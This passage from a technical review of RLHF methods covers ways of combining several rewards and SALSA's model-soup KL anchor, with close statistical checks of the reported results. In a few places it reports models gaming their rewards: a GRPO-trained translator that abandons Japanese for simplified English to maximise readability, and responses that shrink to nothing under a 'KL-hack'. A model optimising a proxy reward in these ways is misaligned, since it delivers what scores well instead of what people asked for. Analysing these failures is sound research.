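Wang and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid sum with the same small PaLM 2 policy and Anthropic preference data as in their single-goal experiments. They used only helpfulness prompts for PPO, because earlier work had found that too many harmlessness prompts made the two goals hard to balance. For the baseline, they tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the best, which was 0.5 for best-of-n sampling and 0.6 on helpfulness for PPO. The log-sigmoid sum has no weights, but its reference values also affect the balance between goals. With a lower reference, a goal's reward levels off sooner, so the policy gains relatively more from improving the other goal. They used the SFT model's median score as the reference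 for both goals in best-of-n, and raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile for PPO.

A response counted as a win only if it beat the SFT model's median on both goals, according to the larger T5-XXL reward model. A new SFT response would win 25% of the time if the goals were independent, but the actual rate should be lower because the two rewards are negatively correlated in the SFT model's responses.

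The log-sigmoid sum beat the tuned baseline in best-of-n, with n up to 191, and in PPO at every level of KL. The weighted sum more often produced responses that scored high on one goal and low on the other.

Part of this gain appears before reward hacking sets in, since best-of-n reaches a KL of only about 4.3 even at n = 191. Wang and colleagues credit the gain in best-of-n, and in PPO at low KL, mainly to the logical AND. With a single goal, the log-sigmoid can't change which response best-of-n selects, because it preserves the order of responses to a prompt. The best-of-n gain must therefore come from how the two rewards combine. The case is less clear for PPO, where the log-sigmoid had already beaten the raw reward at every KL with only one goal. At high KL, the weighted sum's results deteriorated and the gap became much larger, which fits the log-sigmoid's other effect of limiting the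 reward for extreme scores.

The test favours the method, though, because in best-of-n the SFT median was both the reference in the reward and the threshold for a win. The log-sigmoid sum was therefore optimising something very close to the measure of success. The comparison shows that the sum leads to responses that improve on both goals, but not that people would prefer the resulting trade-off. The main comparison also omits the minimum of the two centred scores, which would favour balanced responses too.

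### Stopping each reward at a target

Another approach limits each reward instead of applying a nonlinear transformation to it. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) call the level at which a reward stops tracking quality its proxy point. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two rewards. One measured how much the wording of the generated reply overlapped with that of the real reply, and the other measured whether both replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic measures of text quality and diversity in place of human judgement.

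When training used either reward alone, this evaluation score rose and then fell. The best pair of levels for the two rewards together differed from the two separate proxy points, because the rewards are correlated and raising one also moves the other. Using the joint pair as targets worked better than using the separate points, and better than using the joint pair raised or lowered by 10%.

The training method adjusts the weight of each reward as it goes. If a reward's average is below its target, its weight rises, and if the average is above the target, the weight falls. The researchers compared several versions:

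- Keep the KL as low as possible while every reward exactly hits its target.
- Keep the KL as low as possible while every reward at least reaches its target.
- Maximise the weighted sum while no reward exceeds its target.

The first version did best, and the second came close, though its intent score drifted past the target. The third, a literal cap, did worse than both, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training. Ordinary PPO with fixed weights also did worse than the first two, even though the researchers chose its weights from 10 runs, the same number they used to find the targets. When they trained it for three times as long as its weights were tuned for, it was less stable than the first version.

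Constraints don't remove the problem of one goal paying for another. In the first version, the exact optimum has the form

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(ξ₁·r₁(x,y) + ξ₂·r₂(x,y))

where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the final weights. This is the best policy for an ordinary weighted sum, so the balanced and lopsided responses would still tie if the two weights were equal. The constraints find suitable weights and determine how far to optimise. They also apply only to averages over all the responses, so a policy could meet a target of 0.5 by scoring 0.2 on half of its responses and 0.8 on the rest.

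Finding the targets requires access to the true measure of quality. Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for them within a single run, which saved a lot of computation but still needed repeated evaluations, and these would be expensive with human judges. The experiments cover one small model, one dataset and two rewards, neither of them a preference model, so they demonstrate the method more than they test it for RLHF at scale.

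### Combining policies instead of rewards

Weights are also inconvenient because developers have to choose them before training. Trying 11 different trade-offs between two goals takes 11 training runs. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, needed only two. They trained one policy on each reward, starting from the same model, and then averaged the policies' weights:

θ = λ·θ₁ + (1−λ)·θ₂

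Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two policies' parameters, and moving λ from 0 to 1 gives a range of models without further training.

With LLaMA-7B, the averaged models scored higher on the two rewards than a straight line between the original policies' scores would predict. They also came close to models trained directly on weighted sums. The researchers measured the area between each set of trade-offs and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news summaries, averaging scored 0.367 and weighted-sum training 0.340. On Reddit summaries, averaging was slightly better, at 1.176 compared with 1.186. These figures come from the same reward models that the policies were optimising, so they can't show whether averaging reduces overoptimisation.

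The exact optima show what kind of trade-off to expect. If π₁ and π₂ are the best policies for r₁ and r₂ at the same β, then

π₁(y|x)^λ·π₂(y|x)^(1−λ) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp((λ·r₁ + (1−λ)·r₂)/β)

Multiplying the policies' probabilities in this way therefore gives the best policy for the weighted sum. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) uses closed-form optima like these to combine the outputs of separately trained policies as they generate text, so every policy has to run for every response. Averaging the policies' parameters produces a single model that takes less compute to run but isn't guaranteed to be the best policy for the weighted sum. Both methods let a developer, or even a user, choose the trade-off after training, but neither favours balanced responses any more than a weighted sum does.

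### Normalising each reward separately

Most work from 2025 and 2026 on combining rewards concerns GRPO. The standard approach adds the rewards and then normalises the total within each group of responses, so the reward that varies most dominates the total. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a correlation of 0.20 with the first and 0.98 with the second.

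The neglected goal can even get worse. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) proves that a small update towards a combined score changes each reward in proportion to its covariance with that score. If the two rewards above have a correlation of −0.3, their covariance is −1.5. The first reward has a variance of 1, so its covariance with the sum is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and a small update towards the sum lowers it.

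*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them. If two rewards have a correlation of −0.3, each scaled reward then has a covariance of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 with the sum. This covariance can't be negative with two rewards, but it can with three. For example, if one reward has a correlation of −0.6 with each of the others, its covariance with the sum is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2.

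Their translation experiment shows how far domination can go. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability score varied more. Under ordinary GRPO the model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese altogether, answering with a simplified English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini judged the overall quality of the translations against the untrained model's:

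| | Accuracy | Readability | Sum | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.32 | 50.0% |
| GRPO on the sum | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 35.6% |
| Each reward normalised | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 68.8% |

GRPO got the highest summed reward, as it did with the other two models in the experiment. It optimised the sum successfully, but the sum was a poor measure of translation quality.

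Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, normalise each reward in the same way and then rescale the totals across the whole batch. Their main argument is that ordinary GRPO discards information. If one of two responses meets neither goal, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it meets one goal or both. GDPO gives it 0.71 for one goal and 1.41 for two. These are the main results:

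| | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, tool use | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the length limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the length limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |

The tool-use figures are averages over five training runs. AIME, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems a year, so a gain of 6.3 points is about two problems. With the smallest model, GDPO was more accurate on all five mathematics benchmarks. With the two larger models, it was more accurate in five comparisons, less accurate in four and tied in one. It produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons.

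Normalisation implicitly weights the goals, which may explain why length improved most consistently. If 8 of 16 answers are correct and 15 are within the length limit, the standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.24. Dividing by them makes meeting the length limit worth about twice as much as being correct. So GDPO still has weights, as *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) also argues, but they change from prompt to prompt and are largest for the goal on which the answers differ least.

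Once every response in a group is clearly harmless, the log-sigmoid gives harmlessness very little further weight. Separate normalisation does almost the opposite. It magnifies the small remaining differences in harmlessness, even if they are noise, until harmlessness counts as much as helpfulness.

It doesn't stop a high score on one goal from offsetting a low score on another either. If one response has normalised scores of 1.0 and −0.9 and another has 0.05 on both, each totals 0.1. *GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore drops responses whose scores largely cancel and gives less weight to prompts with many such responses. The paper reports better results than GRPO and GDPO on tool use and on helpfulness and safety. But a dropped response has no effect on the policy, so training doesn't discourage it, whereas the log-sigmoid sum would rank it below a balanced response with the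 same total.

Results from other groups are mixed. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) used GDPO to train an image generator on a preference score and a checklist of whether the image matched the request. The two measures rose by 3.5% and 10.5%, while training on either reward alone made the other worse. The training logs in *What Broke & Why* include four attempts at normalising rewards separately, none of which beat the existing method. The diagnosis was that the secondary rewards had diluted the signal for correct answers, but some runs crashed or ran out of memory, so they aren't clean tests. Lu and Jiang's comparison of nine other ways to combine goals suggests that results also depend on the model. Almost every method made Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers shorter and clearer but less accurate, while most methods improved Qwen3-1.7B's answers in all three respects.

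*What Broke & Why* recommends giving secondary rewards only to correct answers, and the GDPO experiments support this. Reducing the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.5 had little effect, because the length limit was much easier to satisfy than correctness. Giving the length reward only to correct answers, so that a short wrong answer received no reward, raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME with the 7B model from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The untrained model had scored 55.4%, with 85.6% of its answers over the limit.

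## Averaging two supervised models to make the KL anchor

With a model soup as the KL anchor, the KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the average of two SFT models, rather than from the single model it started as. *SALSA* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2024) reports that this beats ordinary PPO with three language models on three benchmarks. But the ordinary PPO runs used a KL coefficient 20 times as large as SALSA's, and none of the experiments separates the effect of the new anchor from the effect of the weaker penalty.

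### Why averaging fine-tuned models works

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model many times with different settings, keep the best version and discard the rest. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, proposed averaging the versions instead:

θ_soup = (θ₁ + … + θ_k)/k

A uniform soup is the equal average of θ₁ to θ_k, the weights of the k fine-tuned models. A greedy soup starts with the model that does best on validation data and tries adding the others from most to least accurate, keeping each one only if the soup's accuracy doesn't fall.

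Averaging depends on the models having shared part of their training. Wortsman and colleagues recount earlier experiments in which two networks started from the same random weights but saw the training data in different orders. On harder datasets, the average of the two did no better than guessing. If the networks shared the first part of their training, averaging them did no harm. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model share a very long first part, which is also why Ramé and colleagues could average reward models. A high learning rate can move a model out of the region of low loss that the fine-tuned versions usually share, and then the averaged model does badly.

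Averaging two models can lower the loss when their weights are off in different directions. Suppose each model has two weights, and its loss is the squared distance from the best point, (0, 0). Models at (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a loss of 1, and their average, (0.5, 0.5), has a loss of 0.5. If the second model is at (0.9, 0.44) instead, its loss is still about 1, but averaging only lowers the loss to 0.95 because both models are off in nearly the same direction.

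Wortsman and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. They measured the angle between two models' changes from the pretrained weights, and averaging helped more when the angle was closer to 90 degrees. Varying the learning rate or the data augmentation made wider angles possible. SALSA varies only the random seed, so it probably gains less from averaging than it could.

The best of 72 fine-tuned versions of CLIP, an image model, classified 80.38% of ImageNet pictures correctly. The uniform soup scored 79.97% and the greedy soup 81.03%. On five altered versions of the test, with sketches and unusual photographs, the best single model averaged 47.83% and the uniform soup 51.45%. Gains were much smaller on text tasks. In seven of eight tests of BERT and T5, the greedy soup's gain over the best of 32 fine-tuned models was 0.8 points or less.

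### Soups of language models

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a set of open post-trained models, comes closest to testing the kind of soup that SALSA needs. It compares SFT models trained on the same data with different seeds to soups made from them. *Limite 1B* (2026) averages the models from three related runs that continued training a small model on about 6 billion tokens of selected text.

| | Mean of the models averaged | Best single model | Soup |
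|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, benchmark average | 60.0 | 60.1 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B, benchmark average | 71.3 | 72.6 | 72.5 |
| Limite 1B, MATH-500, plain prompt | 65.9 | 67.4 | 68.4 |
| Limite 1B, MATH-500, thinking prompt | 73.1 | 74.6 | 80.2 |

The Tulu soups are the best of those the team tried, so their scores slightly overstate how well soups work, and the team still chose to use single models. But the 70B result shows how a soup can be useful. The two seeds scored 70.0 and 72.6, and the average of their weights did almost as well as the better one, while a developer who trained only once could have ended up with the model that scored 70.0.

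Two other reports found gains too small to tell from noise. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) averaged four runs of a model that ranks search results. The soup equalled the best run on one group of tests and beat all four on another by about as much as the runs differed from one another. In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), soups of two seeds of a classifier were 0.4 points more accurate than their members on average, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 0.9. The two seeds disagreed with each other on 9.5% of decisions, while the soup disagreed with each of them on 5.2%. Averaging seeds thus gives a model that lies between its members and is about as good as the better one, except in the thinking-prompt result for Limite 1B.

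### The SALSA procedure

Chegini and colleagues, from the University of Maryland and Apple, used Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. For each model they:

1. Fine-tuned the pretrained model twice on UltraChat-200k, a set of conversations, with different random seeds. This gives two SFT models, π₁ and π₂.
2. Averaged their weights: θ_soup = (1 − α)·θ₁ + α·θ₂, with α = 0.5.
3. Trained a reward model on the preferences in UltraFeedback.
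4. Started the policy from π₁ and trained it with PPO on UltraFeedback prompts, with the soup as the KL anchor.

The objective is the usual one with a different distribution in the penalty:

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_soup)

In ordinary RLHF, the policy and the anchor are identical at the start. The KL is then at its minimum of zero, so the penalty has zero gradient and the first update depends only on the reward. In SALSA, the policy starts at π₁ but the anchor is the soup, which has different weights. The KL is therefore above zero from the first step, and the penalty pulls the policy towards the soup before the policy has learned anything from the reward.

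In the two-response example, π₁ gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. Suppose π₂ gives 0.6 and 0.4. Averaging the weights has no simple effect on the probabilities, but for models that are close together it is roughly like averaging their logits, the numbers a model turns into probabilities. Averaging logits gives the geometric mean of the two models' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. The geometric means are √(0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.693 for A and √(0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.283 for B, so after rescaling, the soup gives A with probability 0.71 and B with probability 0.29.

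Wortsman and colleagues estimate how good this approximation is. If we leave out a factor that calibrates the logits, the loss of the soup minus the loss of the averaged logits is about

½·α(1 − α)·(V − C)

where C is the curvature of the loss along the line between the two models, and V measures how much the models' logits differ across the answers that the soup considers plausible. V is small when the models are similar or when the soup is confident in one answer. A language model often has many plausible next words, so the approximation could be worse for text than for the image classifiers on which they tested it.

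With these numbers, KL(π₁‖π_soup) is 0.021 at the start. If one parameter controls the log-odds of B, as in the earlier calculation, the reward pushes it up by 0.16 and the penalty adds a push of 0.078·β towards the soup. The penalty's push is about half as strong as the reward's at β = 1, and 0.5% as strong at β = 0.01, the value Chegini and colleagues used. The penalty can matter more in practice because it applies to every token, while the reward is given once per response.

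### What the new anchor is worth at β = 0.01

We can rewrite the SALSA objective as an ordinary RLHF objective with a bonus added to the reward:

E[r(x,y) + β·log(π_soup(y|x)/π₁(y|x))] − β·KL(π‖π₁)

Changing the anchor from π₁ to the soup is the same as adding a reward bonus for responses that are more likely under the soup than under π₁. In the example, the bonus is 0.49·β larger for B than for A. At β = 1, B's reward lead over A grows from 1 to 1.49, and the best policy produces B 53% of the time instead of 40%. At β = 0.01, the lead grows only to 1.005, and the best policy barely changes.

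The bonus does matter when several responses have nearly the same reward, because the best policy keeps them in the proportions the anchor gives them. Suppose two good answers score the same, π₁ gives them with probabilities 0.50 and 0.05, and π₂ does the reverse. With π₁ as the anchor, the best policy gives the first answer ten times as often as the second. With the soup, it gives both about equally often. At β = 0.01, though, a reward difference of 0.023 alone produces a ten-to-one ratio, so the anchor determines the ratio only when the two scores are very close.

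Chegini and colleagues explain their gains differently. They argue that the KL penalty keeps PPO close to one SFT model, and that the soup lies in a better region, where the policy can safely explore further.

### Reward along the line between two models

To support this, they measured the mean reward of models along the straight line between two SFT models, before any reinforcement learning. For both Gemma-7B and Llama2-7B, reward on the MT-Bench questions was highest at the midpoint. With three Llama2-7B models as the corners of a triangle, reward rose towards the centre of the triangle and fell outside it.

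This is good evidence that the soup is slightly better than its members, as scored by the reward model. Chegini and colleagues did not have a judge compare the soup's answers with an SFT model's, so some of the improvement could reflect the reward model's errors. MT-Bench also has only 80 questions.

The map of the plane through three SFT models is weaker evidence about the neighbourhood. PPO changes billions of weights and nothing keeps it in that plane, so the map doesn't show what PPO would reach nearby. The team also compared the finished policies and found that SALSA's responses had higher average rewards than PPO's on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, but a smaller β would be expected to have that effect with any anchor.

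### How large are the gains?

GPT-4-Turbo compared the responses of SALSA and PPO on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, which give 160 comparisons. Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems, and the UltraFeedback test set supplied about 2,000 prompts. The last column below gives the p-value from a sign test, which ignores ties and treats every other comparison as a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if neither model were better.

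| Model | Benchmark | Wins–losses–ties | Adjusted win rate | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | MT-Bench | 29–21–110 | 52.5% | 0.32 |
| Llama2-7B | Arena-Hard | 102–62–335 | 54.0% | 0.002 |
| Llama2-7B | UltraFeedback | 477–447–1,075 | 50.8% | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | 30–24–105 | 51.9% | 0.50 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena-Hard | 109–65–326 | 54.4% | 0.001 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 497–401–1,102 | 52.4% | 0.002 |
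| Gemma-2B | MT-Bench | 37–14–109 | 57.2% | 0.002 |
| Gemma-2B | Arena-Hard | 154–117–229 | 53.7% | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 174–147–1,660 | 50.7% | 0.15 |

Five of the nine results are significant at the usual 5% level. Four are still significant at 0.05/9, or 0.0056, a stricter level that guards against chance findings across nine tests. The two turns of an MT-Bench conversation aren't independent, so the Gemma result there is somewhat less certain than its p-value implies.

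All three models show a detectable gain on Arena-Hard, so the SALSA policies were better than the PPO policies on some of these prompts, but not by much. Across all nine comparisons, the judge gave SALSA 1,609 wins, 1,298 losses and 5,051 ties (almost two-thirds of cases), an adjusted win rate of 52%.

All nine differences favour SALSA, but they come from only three pairs of policies, because each trained policy appears in three rows. The comparisons are therefore not independent, and the probability of all nine favouring SALSA by chance is higher than the roughly 1 in 500 that independence would give. Chegini and colleagues report no repeated PPO runs. The two 70B Tulu seeds differed by 2.6 points with no change of method, so a different seed could plausibly move some of these results by as much as SALSA did.

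### PPO barely improved on the SFT model

The next table shows how often each method won and lost against the SFT model.

| Model | Benchmark | PPO against SFT | SALSA against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | MT-Bench | 23–21 | 36–28 |
| Llama2-7B | Arena-Hard | 58–52 | 91–44 |
| Llama2-7B | UltraFeedback | 443–417 | 504–415 |
| Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | 28–23 | 42–23 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena-Hard | 71–67 | 126–69 |
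| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 455–450 | 465–388 |
| Gemma-2B | MT-Bench | 14–8 | 40–18 |
| Gemma-2B | Arena-Hard | 24–19 | 154–116 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 276–129 | 300–129 |

PPO has a detectable advantage over the SFT model in only one row, Gemma on UltraFeedback. SALSA has one in every row except Llama on MT-Bench. (For Mistral on UltraFeedback, the paper prints an adjusted win rate of 50.65% for PPO, but 455 wins, 450 losses and 1,095 ties give 50.1%.)

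PPO may have done poorly on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard because it hardly changed the SFT model. On Arena-Hard, 451 of 494 comparisons (91%) between Gemma's PPO and SFT models were ties, compared with only 46% between SALSA and the SFT model. Chegini and colleagues suggest instead that the benchmarks' prompts differ from the training data. This is less likely, because PPO also failed to beat the SFT model on UltraFeedback with Llama and Mistral, and those runs trained on UltraFeedback prompts with a reward model fitted to UltraFeedback preferences.

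We should expect a strong penalty to keep a policy almost where it started. The PPO runs started with β = 0.2 and the SALSA runs with β = 0.01. At the optimum, a one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's odds by e⁵, or about 150, when β = 0.2, and by e¹⁰⁰ when β = 0.01. The comparison is therefore between a PPO policy that had little freedom to follow the reward and a SALSA policy that had a great deal.

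Chegini and colleagues say they used the β that gave each method its highest win rate. They also ran PPO at β = 0.01, where it broke down and produced gibberish, while SALSA gave its best results at the same β. If that held up over repeated runs, it would be the strongest argument for SALSA, because it would show that the soup lets a policy use a weak penalty without breaking down.

The evidence for it is thin. The claim is that the soup allows a larger KL, but the appendix gives no KL measurements for either method and prints only one gibberish response from PPO. It also gives no results for PPO with β between 0.01 and 0.2, such as the 0.05 that Shen and colleagues used. The rewritten objective makes the contrast between the two methods hard to explain. At β = 0.01, the soup can cancel a one-point reward for gibberish only by giving that response e¹⁰⁰ times less probability than π₁ does.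 Over 500 tokens, that is an average difference of 0.2 in log-probability per token. Two models could disagree that much about gibberish, but nobody has measured whether they do. If they don't, the contrast must come from the course of training or from chance in a single run.

Chegini and colleagues don't say which prompts they used to choose the β with the highest win rate. If they used the benchmark prompts, the reported win rates are a little too high for both methods, and more so for whichever method they tried with more settings.

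### Why a high β fails

SALSA can't use a large β. Chegini and colleagues found that responses shrank towards zero length when they raised it. They call this a KL-hack and explain that an empty response has a KL of zero.

This affects SALSA in particular because its policy starts at a distance from the anchor. Suppose the policy and the soup differ by an average KL of 0.02 per token. The total KL is then 6 for a 300-token response and 2 for a 100-token response. At β = 0.2, the shorter response's penalty is smaller by 0.8 points of reward, enough to influence training. At β = 0.01, the difference is 0.04. In ordinary PPO, the penalty starts at zero for both lengths, so it doesn't push the policy toward shorter responses early in training.

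However, a correctly computed KL penalty wouldn't be zero for empty responses, because stopping also has a probability. If the soup stops at once in 1 of 10,000 cases, a policy that always stops at once has a KL of log 10,000, or 9.2, which is more than the 6 for the full response. The KL of an empty response is zero only if the program leaves out the token that ends it. The policy could also avoid the penalty at any response length by matching the soup. The shrinking therefore seems to come from an implementation error or from the path training takes, and starting the policy from the soup might remove it.

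### The mixing weight and the number of models

For Mistral on Arena-Hard, Chegini and colleagues varied α, the share of the second model in the soup, and chose a new β for each value of α. The win rate over PPO rose until α reached 0.5 and fell after that. Work on images gives some independent support for an even split. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) averages a pretrained model with its fine-tuned version and finds that a weight of 0.5 performs at most 0.4 percentage points worse than the best weight.

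At α = 1, where the policy starts from π₁ and the anchor is π₂ alone, the adjusted win rate over PPO was only 43.07%. On 500 prompts, that means about 69 more losses than wins, too many for chance in the choice of prompts to explain. The team attributes this to the policy ending up in a region of low reward near π₂. But π₂ differs from π₁ only in its random seed, so it should be about as good an anchor. Unless this π₂ was unusually bad, the result suggests that starting the policy away from its anchor does harm. SALSA's policy also starts away from its anchor, though less far.

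With Llama2-7B, the win rate also rose as the soup grew from one model (standard PPO) to two and then three. Chegini and colleagues averaged two models in their main experiments to save computation. They also tried a separate KL penalty for each SFT model, but this didn't beat PPO.

### Starting from the soup

These are the combinations of starting model and anchor that bear on the explanation:

| Policy starts from | KL anchor | Result |
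|---|---|---|
| π₁ | π₁, β = 0.2 | The PPO baseline |
| π₁ | π₁, β = 0.01 | Gibberish |
| π₁ | Soup, β = 0.01 | 51% to 57% against the PPO baseline |
| π₁ | π₂, β chosen again | 43% against the PPO baseline |
| Soup | Soup | Not run |
| Soup, no reinforcement learning | None | Scored by the reward model only |

The last two rows list the important missing comparisons. If the soup alone beat the SFT model about as often as SALSA does, reinforcement learning would have added little. Testing this needs no further training. If PPO did better when it both started from the soup and used it as the anchor, the benefit would come from starting with a better model, and using different models for the start and the anchor would hurt performance.

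In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested an averaged starting point on school mathematics. For Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, they averaged an early and a late checkpoint from the same supervised run, then trained with GRPO, rewarding correct answers. Training from the average reached higher accuracy with less data than training from the late checkpoint or an early one.

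Their explanation is that long supervised training made the model more likely to be right on one attempt but also made it repeat the same solution, so 32 attempts helped less than they had earlier. Averaging the early and late checkpoints kept the late one's accuracy and much of the early one's variety, which gave reinforcement learning more kinds of correct solution to build on. SALSA averages two seeds trained for equally long, which don't differ in this way, so its soup might gain less. The result still makes the soup a promising starting point for a policy, although SALSA doesn't use it as one.

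Chegini and colleagues presented SALSA at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024 under the title *Model Soup for Better RLHF*. No other group appears to have published a replication.

### What the second model costs

SALSA needs one extra supervised run for each extra model it averages. In *Tulu 3*, one supervised run took 192 GPU-hours for the 8B model (32 GPUs for 6 hours) and 3,200 GPU-hours for the 70B model (64 GPUs for 50 hours). Many developers train several seeds anyway and could average the models they would otherwise discard.

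Averaging the weights takes almost no computation. During PPO the soup replaces the reference model, so memory still holds four networks and each update takes as much computation as before. Searching for β probably takes more computation than the averaging, since the best value for ordinary PPO was 20 times SALSA's and, according to Chegini and colleagues, a high value makes the responses disappear.

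## Other ways to build the KL anchor

Developers can penalise the policy separately for departing from each of two SFT models instead of averaging the models' weights. They can also let the anchor move as the policy improves. In theory, separate penalties give almost the same anchor as weight averaging, while a moving anchor acts much like a smaller β. This effective β can fall to zero if nothing ties the moving anchor to the original SFT model.

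### Two penalties make one anchor

Suppose the penalty is the mean of the policy's KL from π₁ and its KL from π₂. Both are averages over the policy's own responses, so we can combine the logarithms:

½·KL(π‖π₁) + ½·KL(π‖π₂) = E[log(π/√(π₁·π₂))]

The product under the square root isn't a probability distribution, because its square roots don't add up to 1. Let C(x) be their sum over all responses, and let π_g = √(π₁·π₂)/C(x), the normalised geometric mean. Then

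½·KL(π‖π₁) + ½·KL(π‖π₂) = KL(π‖π_g) − log C(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. Using two penalties therefore gives the same optimal policy as using one penalty with π_g as the anchor.

For example, suppose π₁ gives two responses probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and π₂ gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The square root of the product of the two policies' probabilities is √0.16 = 0.4 for each response, so C is 0.8, the anchor is (0.5, 0.5) and the constant is −log 0.8 = 0.223. A policy equal to π₁ has a KL of 0 from π₁ and 0.832 from π₂, with a mean of 0.416. Its KL from the anchor is 0.193, and adding the constant gives the same 0.416.

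A geometric mean is small whenever either probability is very small. If π₁ gives a response with probability 0.1 and π₂ gives it with probability 0.00001, the geometric mean is 0.001 before normalising, while the ordinary average is 0.05. If either model assigns a response zero probability, so does the anchor. This discourages odd responses that only one model tends to give, but also good ones that only one model has learned.

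### How this differs from a soup

A soup of two similar models is also approximately a normalised geometric mean. The difference is that a soup normalises at every token, while the two penalties normalise once over whole responses. If C_t is the sum of the square roots for the next token, then approximately

½·KL(π‖π₁) + ½·KL(π‖π₂) ≈ KL(π‖π_soup) + E[sum of −log C_t over the response]

The extra term measures how much the two SFT models' predictions differ along the policy's response. It discourages passages where they differ, and because it is never negative, it also discourages long responses. For similar models, −log C_t is about as large as the KL between π₁ and the soup. At the earlier figure of 0.02 per token, the term adds a penalty of about 6β to a 300-token response, which is 0.06 points of reward at β = 0.01 and 1.2 points at β = 0.2.

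The soup and PPO with two KL penalties should behave similarly when β is small and the SFT models are close together. The soup uses less memory, because PPO with two penalties has to keep both SFT models loaded.

### SALSA's test of two penalties

Chegini and colleagues compared the two-penalty version with ordinary PPO on Mistral-7B. One set of results has 69 wins, 85 losses and 340 ties, an adjusted win rate of 48.4%. The other has 20 wins, 29 losses and 111 ties, or 47.2%. The paper labels the first set MT-Bench and the second Arena-Hard, but the labels look swapped. The first set has 494 comparisons and the second has 160, while the paper's other tables have about 500 for Arena-Hard and 160 for MT-Bench.

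Most comparisons were ties, so the results can't show that two penalties are worse than PPO. A sign test gives p-values of about 0.23 and 0.25, or 0.09 if we pool the decided comparisons. The 95% intervals for the adjusted win rates are roughly 46 to 51% and 43 to 51%, which rule out a large advantage over PPO but not a small one.

The stronger evidence against two penalties is indirect. On Arena-Hard, SALSA's adjusted win rate over PPO with the same model was 54.4%, six points higher than the two-penalty run's, and that gap is about three times its standard error. Chegini and colleagues conclude that averaging the weights is crucial, but they trained one policy with each method and don't report β for the two-penalty run. If that run used PPO's 0.2 instead of SALSA's 0.01, we would expect a result close to PPO's however they built the anchor.

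### Exact solutions for several reference models

Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, prove the geometric-mean result for any number of models and any weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1. The best policy is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^w₁·π₂(y|x)^w₂·…·exp(r(x,y)/β)

An earlier method by Le and colleagues (2024) optimised only a lower bound on this objective. Its solution uses a harmonic mean instead of the geometric mean, which makes it even more cautious.

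Aminian and colleagues also solve the problem with the KL reversed. Ordinary RLHF uses KL(π‖π_ref), which researchers call the reverse KL and which averages over the policy's responses. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference model's responses. With several models, the forward version has the ordinary average of their probabilities, π̄, as its anchor. The best policy is

π*(y|x) = β·π̄(y|x)/(Z̃(x) − r(x,y))

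where Z̃(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table compares the anchors for two models that both like response A but disagree about B and C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ | 0.600 | 0.399 | 0.001 |
| π₂ | 0.600 | 0.001 | 0.399 |
| Geometric mean (reverse KL) | 0.938 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Harmonic mean (Le and colleagues) | 0.993 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Ordinary average (forward KL) | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

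The geometric mean mostly keeps responses that all the reference models are likely to produce, while the ordinary average also keeps responses that only one of them is likely to produce. Aminian and colleagues point out that the forward KL, which leads to the ordinary average, therefore encourages more varied responses.

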